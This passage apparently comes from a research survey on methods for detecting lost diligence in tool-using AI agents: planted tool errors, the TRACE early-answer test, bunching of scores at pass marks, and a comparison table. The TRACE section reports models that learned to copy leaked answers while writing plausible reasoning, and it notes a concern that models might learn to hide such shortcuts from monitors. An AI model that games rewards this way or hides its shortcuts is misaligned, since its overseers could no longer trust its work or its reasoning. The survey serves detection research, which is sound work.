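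In other versions, later results could be false too. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a fresh check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned altered data. These agents were diligent in the sense that they gathered more evidence, so it would be wrong to count them with agents that never checked.

A planted error should reappear when the agent repeats the same tool call, but the agent should be able to find the correct value another way, such as by reading the original table. Researchers also need to record what the agent did to check, if anything, because they can't tell from the final answer alone whether it never checked or was misled by its check.

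### Forcing an early answer

An agent can also write out checks that have no effect on its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a method called TRACE to measure how much of its written reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. It works like this:

1. Cut off the model's reasoning at several points.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately and score the answer. (For mathematics, the researchers averaged the reward over five answers.)
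3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning that the model had written, and calculate the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

If $R(t)$ is the average reward after a share $t$ of the reasoning, the score is

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt .$$

Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 at the first cut and 1 at all the others, which gives an area of 0.975 if straight lines join the points. A model that has to work out the answer might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of 0.275.

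To test the method, the researchers trained models on tasks with a shortcut. In one version, the correct answer to a math problem appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy it while writing plausible reasoning, and the length of that reasoning didn't reveal which models were copying. For comparison, a much larger model checked the reasoning for signs of cheating.

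The researchers scored both methods by F1, which is 1 when a method flags every response that used the shortcut and no others. For a three-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, and the larger model scored about 0.7. In programming, where the prompt contained a full solution, TRACE scored 0.6 and a somewhat smaller reader scored below 0.1.

A high TRACE score doesn't establish that an agent leans on its tools, even though a leaked answer is much like a perfect tool. The score shows only that the model could have answered early, which can have innocent causes, such as an easy task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, forced answers were already accurate near the start of the reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models still answered easy questions correctly after researchers tampered with their reasoning, but on hard questions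 they followed the faulty reasoning to a wrong answer.

Hard tasks don't remove the problem entirely. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens on harder benchmarks came after the predicted answer had settled. Other models may differ. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to predict a small reasoning model's final choice from its internal state a quarter of the way through and was right 29.4% of the time, hardly better than the 26.7% from always naming the most common choice. Each model therefore needs its own baseline, measured on tasks of the same difficulty.

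TRACE has a worse problem when the tool is accurate, because it can flag an agent for checking the tool's answer. Suppose a calculator gives two agents the right answer after each has written 200 tokens. One agent writes 50 more tokens and submits the answer. It could have stopped at any point in the last 20% of its reasoning and still earned the reward, so its score is about 0.2. The other writes 800 more tokens to check the result before submitting the same answer, so its score is about 0.8 and TRACE would flag it.

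Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary reasoning can inflate the score, and suggest measuring the inflation on questions without a shortcut. For agents with tools, researchers should also score the model with the same tool before and after training. Even then, a check that confirms a correct answer doesn't raise the score. The same is true of the attention-based measure of influence in two-agent teams.

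The researchers also warn against penalising high scores in training. They expect a model would learn to hide the shortcut until the end of its reasoning, though they haven't tested this.

### Results that cluster at the mark

If agents do just enough to pass, many of their results should lie just above the pass mark. Economists call this clustering bunching, and they first used it to study how people respond to taxes. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes kinks, where the slope of an incentive changes, from notches, where its level jumps, as a pass-fail reward does at the pass mark.

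*Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which applies the method to money launderers who keep transfers below the amounts that trigger an alert, explains the usual approach. Researchers sort the results into narrow bands and fit a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many results would have fallen in each band if the threshold didn't exist. For a pass mark, if $n_j$ is the number of results in band $j$ and $\hat c_j$ is the number the curve predicts,

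$$\text{excess} = \sum_{\text{just above}} (n_j - \hat c_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{missing} = \sum_{\text{just below}} (\hat c_j - n_j).$$

If the curve predicts 40 patches on each side of the mark, but there are 60 above it and 22 below, then there are 20 excess patches above the mark and 18 missing below it.

This approach assumes that the pass mark affects only results near it. That assumption fits agents that work a little harder to pass, but an agent that reduces its effort could drop to the pass mark from far above it. The curve would then be fitted to results that the pass mark had already changed.

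A cluster of scores near the pass mark can also form for reasons unrelated to the mark. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines Colombian public contracts, whose values often cluster at round numbers. The thresholds there differ between public bodies and from year to year, so a cluster caused by the threshold rather than by rounding should move when the threshold does. The equivalent test for agents is to train copies with different pass marks. Recalculating the pass rate at stricter marks, as in *ORAgentBench*, isn't the same test because it doesn't change what the agents were aiming for.

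The method needs results on a finer scale than pass or fail. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents get full credit for making code faster only if they beat the speed-up of a reference solution. The benchmark also records the measured speed-up for 3,837 correct results, at steps with different thresholds, so researchers could test whether clusters of results move with the threshold. The benchmark treats any function that became slower as unchanged, which creates an artificial cluster that researchers would have to allow for. They would also need to know whether the agents could estimate the threshold, because otherwise the agents couldn't aim for it.

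Noise is the biggest obstacle. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) explains that a cluster spreads over a range when people can't control their results exactly. Suppose the pass mark is 70, every agent aims for 72 and scores vary with a standard deviation of 5. About 34% of the agents fail, and only 16% score between 70 and 72. The scores form a single broad hump, which would look much the same if there were no pass mark and the agents averaged 72. Noise can just as easily hide the dip that Bertola predicted around an exam's pass mark.

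*Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) models the whole distribution as a mixture instead of assuming that people can hit the threshold exactly. In simulations, *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (2024) found that the usual methods may underestimate how strongly people respond and overstate how certain the estimate is.

*Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* also found that South African firms with paid tax advisers clustered more sharply than others. A similar effect could complicate comparisons between tools. A better tool may help an agent predict whether it will pass, and its results would then cluster more tightly even if the level it aimed for had not changed.

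### Choosing a method

Researchers who can't train a model can still plant errors in its tools or study its scores. But to link lost diligence to the pass mark, they have to train the model with a different reward.

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies, two rewards and two tools | Whether a better tool reduces diligence more under a pass-fail reward | The graded reward may help for other reasons; a single run of each kind is too noisy | Training, the reward and the tools |
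| Counting checks | How often an agent tries to verify its work | Includes useless checks and misses unwritten ones | Full records of runs |
| Tests or reviews of hidden quality | Whether passing work is sound | A reviewer may share the tool's blind spots; a better tool changes which tasks pass | The finished work and independent facts |
| Planted errors | Whether an agent catches a tool's mistakes | Trust may be reasonable; a repeated call may return the truth | Control of the tool's output |
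| Compulsory checking | Whether an agent could have caught a mistake it missed | A second attempt may succeed without any real check | The agent's instructions and the tool's output |
| TRACE | How early an agent could have earned its reward | Flags easy tasks, honest tools and careful checking of a right answer | The reasoning, the reward and the ability to restart the model partway |
| Clustering | Whether results gather just above the mark | Noise hides clusters; rounding and better aim can create or sharpen them | Many results on a fine scale, preferably with different marks |
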